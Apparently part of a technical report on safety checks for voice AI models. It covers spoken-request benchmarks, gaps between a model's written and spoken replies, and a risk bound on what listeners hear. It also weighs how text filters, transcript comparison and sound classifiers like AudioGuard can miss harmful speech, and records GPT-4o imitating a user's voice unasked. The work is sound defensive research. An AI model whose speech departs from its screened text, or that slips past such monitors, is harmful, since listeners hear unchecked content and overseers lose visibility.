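Savoldi and colleagues also built a benchmark, RedVox, with harmful and stereotyping requests in five European languages, many of them recorded by volunteers. A language model graded the replies of eight models as text. It classed a reply as "safe by accident" if the reply was harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. This applied to 9.9 percent of gpt-realtime-2's replies, the highest share for any model. The category would also be useful in tests of spoken output, because garbled speech could make a reply harmless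 by accident too. An assistant that wrote dangerous instructions but spoke them too unclearly to be understood would pass a test that checked only whether the listener had heard anything harmful.

Researchers have studied spoken requests more than spoken replies, and their results differ. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same harmful requests in text and speech, in English and Chinese, and found that they refused about equally often. Savoldi and colleagues found more harmful replies when the dangerous part of a request was spoken than when it was written. They used natural voices and other languages, and added a written follow-up question to their spoken requests, any of which could explain why their result differs. *VoxSafeBench* also tested risks that only the sound reveals, such as a child's voice asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Models often failed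 to act on such cues, although the strongest ones usually responded appropriately when the same cue was stated in words. These results concern how models respond to a user's speech, not whether a model's own speech matches the reply it writes.

None of these studies compares a refusal in the text stream with the spoken reply to the same request. Chen and colleagues counted written refusals, Wu and colleagues counted spoken ones, and Tan and colleagues measured both outputs but asked about maths. How often models write a refusal but say something else is therefore unknown, even for the open models that researchers could test most easily.

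A tester could label the text and the audio of each spoken reply to a harmful request, and add a text-only reply to the same request, as in the maths tests. This would show whether a refusal the model gives in text alone is already missing from the text it generates alongside speech. The tester would have to repeat the measurement after each round of training, because JO-OPD widened one model's gap between text and speech accuracy from at most four points to more than 20.

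## Safety checks that rely on the text

Safety training lowers the chance of a harmful reply but does not rule it out, so developers also run automatic checks while an assistant is talking. Many of them screen the text, which protects the listener only if three premises hold:

1. The text is safe.
2. The audio says the text.
3. The words are all that matters.

The first premise has to hold for the text the model writes while it speaks. Safe answers in text-only mode do not establish this, because of the output-mode gap. The second premise fails when the voice skips, changes or adds words. The third fails when tone or another sound changes what the words convey.

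### Adding up the risks

If a listener hears something harmful, at least one of three things has gone wrong. Harmful text passed the filter, the spoken words differed from the text in a harmful way, or the delivery did. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(harmful speech) ≤ P(harmful text passes) + P(harmful difference in wording) + P(harmful difference in delivery)

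This holds even if the failures tend to occur together. The true risk can be lower than the sum, for example when the text is harmful but the speech is too garbled to do harm.

Suppose, using invented rates, that harmful text passes the filter in 1 of every 10,000 replies, and that the speech differs harmfully from the text in wording in 3 and in delivery in 2. The listener's risk is then at most 6 in 10,000. If the developer makes the text filter ten times better, the first rate falls to 0.1 and the limit on the listener's risk falls to 5.1. That is a drop of only 15 percent, although a test of the text would show a tenfold improvement.

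A developer who ignores the last two terms is assuming they are zero, which small listening tests cannot justify. By the same calculation as for spoken refusals, showing that harmful differences occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies would require checking about 30,000 replies and finding no harmful differences. All three rates also have to describe the same kind of conversation. Adding a filter's miss rate on dangerous requests to a voice's error rate on audiobook sentences would give a meaningless total.

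### How OpenAI checked GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early set of safeguards for a model that generates speech directly. The company ran its existing moderation classifier over transcripts of what the user and the model said, and blocked the output in certain severe categories. To test the model, it converted the prompts of existing text tests into speech with a synthesiser. It scored only the words of the replies, except in tests of the sound itself, such as those for voice cloning.

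| Result | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% |
| Replies that did not refuse unnecessarily | 81% | 82% |

OpenAI concluded that its training against harmful text had carried over to audio. The scores support this for refusals, although 7 percent of replies were unsafe in audio and 5 percent in text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of speaking, because the prompts changed from text to speech too. It also cannot test the third premise, since a transcript leaves out the delivery. It may test the second, depending on how OpenAI made the transcripts, but OpenAI's description of the test does not specify this. A separate recogniser would have picked up many wrong words, whereas the model's own text stream would not have shown them.

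OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because hearing such content may be more harmful than reading it. It also acknowledged that transcripts miss background noises, sound effects and changes of voice. In rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked.

To catch such changes, OpenAI built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the approved one while the model is generating audio, and blocks the output if they do not match. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice, and 4 percent of its alarms were false in English and 5 percent in other languages. False alarms would probably make up a larger share in real calls, where the model rarely changes its voice.

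### What OpenAI and Google document now

OpenAI extends its text monitoring to GPT‑Live, but developers who build assistants on its realtime models have to add their own checks. *Building Voice Agents*, OpenAI's guide to its software for such assistants, describes output checks that run on the transcript as it arrives. By default, they run after every 100 characters and again at the end of the reply.

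The checks run alongside the reply and do not hold back the audio. OpenAI explains that speaking usually takes longer than generating the transcript, so a check can "often" stop unsafe output before the user hears it. Whether it does depends largely on how far the transcript is ahead of the voice. If the transcript arrived only as fast as the voice, the user would hear 100 characters, or roughly seven seconds of English speech, before the first check began. Developers can run checks at shorter intervals, but each check then has less new text to judge.

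The guide also says that interrupted replies have no final transcript, and that the software stores audio in the conversation history only if the developer turns this on. With the default settings, a developer may therefore have no complete record of an interrupted reply.

OpenAI's documentation does not make clear how the transcript of the assistant's speech is produced. OpenAI's *server events* describes the default output as audio plus a transcript, and developers cannot request ordinary text output at the same time. In the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, *Class ResponseAudioTranscriptDeltaEvent* calls the transcript a "model-generated transcription of audio output", which could mean the voice model's own text stream or a second model's transcription. Either method could explain why the transcript appears before the speech is heard, since a service can generate and transcribe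 audio faster than it plays.

Google's *Live API capabilities guide* lists the output transcript as an optional setting for Gemini 3.8 Live, the company's current voice model. An application that leaves it off has no transcript to screen. The documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, says that the service infers the transcript's language from the model's audio response, which suggests, but does not prove, that a recogniser processes the audio. The documentation page *outputTranscription property* says that the transcript and the audio have no guaranteed order, although the server tries to send them close together. A filter for Google's models therefore may not receive the words before the user hears them.

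A safety check on the model's text stream can run early enough to prevent harm, but it works only if the speech matches the text. A transcript that a speech recogniser makes from the audio is better evidence of the spoken words, but it isn't available until the service has generated the sound, so a check that uses it may come too late.

### What each check covers

The table sets the main kinds of check against the three terms of the bound:

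| Check | Harmful text | Difference in wording | Difference in delivery | Delay before the user hears a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the text stream | Caught if the filter recognises it | Missed | Missed | Time to write and check the sentence |
| Transcribe the audio separately and screen that | Caught if the voice says it | Caught if the new words look harmful | Missed | Time to generate, transcribe and check the audio |
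| Compare the transcript with the text stream | Missed | Caught unless the recogniser hides it | Missed | Time to generate and transcribe the audio |
| Send approved text to a separate synthesiser | Depends on the text filter | Mostly prevented | Limited to the synthesiser's own delivery | Time to write, check and start reading the sentence |
| Classify the sound | Missed | Missed | Caught for the voices and sounds it covers | Time to generate and classify the audio |

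The delays apply only if the application holds the audio until the check finishes. A check that runs during playback adds no delay, but the user may hear the harmful part before the check finishes.

### Why a text filter needs buffered audio

In many speech models, the text runs slightly ahead of the voice, but the lead may not give a filter enough time to check the text before the model speaks it. At 12.5 frames a second, a two-frame lead lasts 160 milliseconds, and a two-second lead requires 25 frames.

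A fast filter can run within 160 milliseconds, but English speech uses only about 3.3 text tokens a second. If the model generates text at the pace of its speech, a 160-millisecond lead over the audio covers about half a token, and even a two-second lead covers six or seven. In "You should never take these two medicines together", the filter might have to return a result before it receives the last few words, which determine whether the advice is correct.

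*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for chatbots that display text. The system holds tokens in a buffer until a sentence is complete, checks everything written so far, and shows the sentence only if it passes. The chatbot writes the next sentence during the check, so most of the checking happens in the background. Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average.

To do the same for speech, an application has to hold the audio as well. If the model needs *w* seconds to write a sentence, the check takes *c* seconds and the normal lead is *ℓ* seconds, the wait between the first text token and the first sound is

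wait = max(*ℓ*, *w* + *c*)

The table applies this to a 13-token sentence, which takes about four seconds to say, with *c* = 0.036. Without a filter, the wait would equal the lead.

| Writing speed | Time to write the sentence | Wait with a 160 ms lead | Wait with a 2-second lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 tokens a second, in step with the voice | 3.9 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 12.5 tokens a second, one per frame | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 2.0 s |
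| 75 tokens a second | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 2.0 s |

With such a filter, a model that writes in step with its voice would be too slow for natural conversation. It could also fall silent between sentences. If the first sentence lasted four seconds and the second had 20 tokens, which would take about six seconds to write, the user would hear a gap of about two seconds. Models that write quickly can finish a sentence before the user notices much delay.

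Across five collections of test conversations, SentGuard detected 90.5 percent of unsafe replies within two sentences, but only about 80 percent within the first. Some of the replies it caught only at the second sentence may not have been unsafe until then. In the others, the first unsafe sentence would already have been released, and an application cannot take back speech that a listener has heard. SentGuard also wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe replies at some point. That rate would probably be lower in everyday conversation, because safety tests contain many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

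Yu and colleagues developed and tested SentGuard only on text. They caution that harmful content in audio may unfold continuously, without explicit sentence boundaries, so an audio version would need other ways to divide it. Running the existing filter on a speech model's text stream avoids part of this problem because the text has punctuation, but the application must still find where the approved sentence ends in the audio. In GLM-4-Voice, for instance, text and audio alternate in fixed-length blocks, and a sentence can end in the middle of a block.

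### Filtering between the Thinker and the Talker

A Thinker–Talker model has a natural place for a filter, between the module that writes and the module that speaks. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* lists safety filters, document retrieval and calls to other programs as uses the design allows. The list describes a design aim and is not evidence that a particular filter works.

Checking the first sentence before the model speaks it would add little delay. The Qwen team calculates that, for a single user, the first sound arrives 234 milliseconds after the request and the Thinker writes 75 tokens a second. Waiting for the other 12 tokens of a 13-token sentence would add 160 milliseconds, and a check as fast as SentGuard's would add another 36. The voice would then start after about 430 milliseconds, which is still within the range of ordinary conversation. With six simultaneous users, the first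 sound takes 1.2 seconds even without a check, so server load can add more delay than the check does.

This filter controls what the Talker receives, which addresses the first premise. The Talker could still misread the approved text or speak it in an unsuitable tone.

### Checking the words in the audio

An application can find wrong words by transcribing the audio with an independent recogniser and running a text filter on the transcript. Audio is often generated faster than it plays, so the check can start before the speech would have finished playing. The Qwen team calculates that Qwen3-Omni needs 0.47 seconds to generate each second of audio. At that rate, a four-second sentence would be ready for the recogniser after about 1.9 seconds, and a 20-second reply after 9.4 seconds. Checking one sentence at a time is therefore much more practical than waiting for the whole reply.

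A content filter would still miss many errors that are harmful only in context, such as the invented cancellation in the call about device-protection plans. Comparing a transcript of the speech with the text stream can reveal extra words, whatever their subject.

The comparison needs the model's own text stream, not a vendor's transcript made from the audio. The application also has to leave out text that has not been spoken yet. Its rule for stopping should give extra weight to negations, numbers and names.

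In the earlier example with invented rates, a comparison that caught 90 percent of harmful differences in wording would lower that term from 3 to 0.3 in 10,000. The bound would fall from 6 to 3.3 in 10,000, a much larger gain than the tenfold better text filter gave. But if recogniser errors made the comparison stop just 1 percent of normal replies, it would interrupt about 100 normal replies for every three harmful ones. Ending the call each time would frustrate users, so the application would need a milder response, such as generating the sentence again or having another voice read it.

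### Using a separate synthesiser

An application can also avoid using the model's voice. OpenAI's realtime models have a text-only setting, so a developer can give the model the user's audio directly, check its written answer, and send the approved text to an ordinary speech synthesiser. This restores the last step of the older pipeline but keeps the model's access to the user's tone and accent. The answers may also improve, since the open models that Tan and colleagues tested solved more maths problems when they did not have to produce speech.

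The synthesiser has only the approved text to work from, so it is unlikely to add a long invented passage. It can still misread a number, and a cheerful default voice could be wrong for a warning about a stroke. The user also has to wait for the text, the check and the start of synthesis. The assistant would lose some of the attractive features of newer assistants, including the ability to adjust its voice to the user's way of speaking. The delay and the lost features may be acceptable when the speech concerns a dosage or a bank transfer.

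### Classifying the sound itself

Some risks can be heard in a recording but don't appear in its transcript. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) therefore combines two detectors, one for the sound and one for the words. SoundGuard analyses the recording directly for features of the speaker, such as a child's voice or an imitation of a public figure, and for sounds such as gunfire or screams. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the transcript to a text classifier. This classifier was trained partly on text that had been converted to speech and transcribed back, so that it would tolerate transcription errors.

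Each detector produces scores between 0 and 1, and simple rules combine them. One rule might be

block if *s*(public figure's voice) ≥ τ₁ and *c*(misinformation) ≥ τ₂

where *s* is a score from SoundGuard, *c* is a score from ContentGuard, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. With both thresholds at 0.5, a false claim that scores 0.7 would trigger the rule in a voice that scores 0.9 but not in one that scores 0.1. A developer can change the rules for a new application without retraining either detector.

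Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models they had instructed to act as safety judges. An answer counted as correct only if it identified both the risk in the sound and the risk in the words. For clips without speech, it had to identify only the risk in the sound.

| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in which voice and words combine to create a risk | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
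| Harmful sounds without speech | 87.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Difficult clips made with a commercial voice generator | 89.0% | 73.2% | 40.0% |
| Average of all seven tests | 87.1% | 74.0% | 67.2% |
| Time per clip | 1.4 s | 3.2 s | 2.5 s |

Part of AudioGuard's lead probably comes from training on the risk categories used in the first three tests. On the four tests not made for this study, its lead was smaller, and its lowest score was 74.3 percent. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. On the clips from the voice generator, Kang and colleagues report that SoundGuard is 79.0 percent accurate on the sound alone, yet the combined system scores 89.0 percent on a stricter test that requires both the sound and the words to be right. The general finding that a dedicated sound detector helps is more convincing than the exact percentages.

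AudioGuard is fast enough to check replies one sentence at a time, but the user would notice a pause. If a model took 1.9 seconds to generate a sentence and AudioGuard took its average of 1.4 seconds to check it, the user would wait about 3.3 seconds for the first sound. The table overstates AudioGuard's speed advantage over the commercial models, because their times include the internet connection, while AudioGuard ran on a local machine.

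Detectors of this kind also need a set of approved voices to compare against. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-4o could check every reply against a short list of preset voices. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, announces support for custom voices, so the approved voice can now differ between applications.

SoundGuard's categories cover who is speaking and what other sounds are present, but not stress or sarcasm, so a refusal in a mocking tone would probably pass. A developer could add an emotion classifier, but the one that Lin and colleagues checked agreed with human listeners only moderately. If it were used to stop replies automatically, it would interrupt many suitable ones and let some unsuitable ones through.
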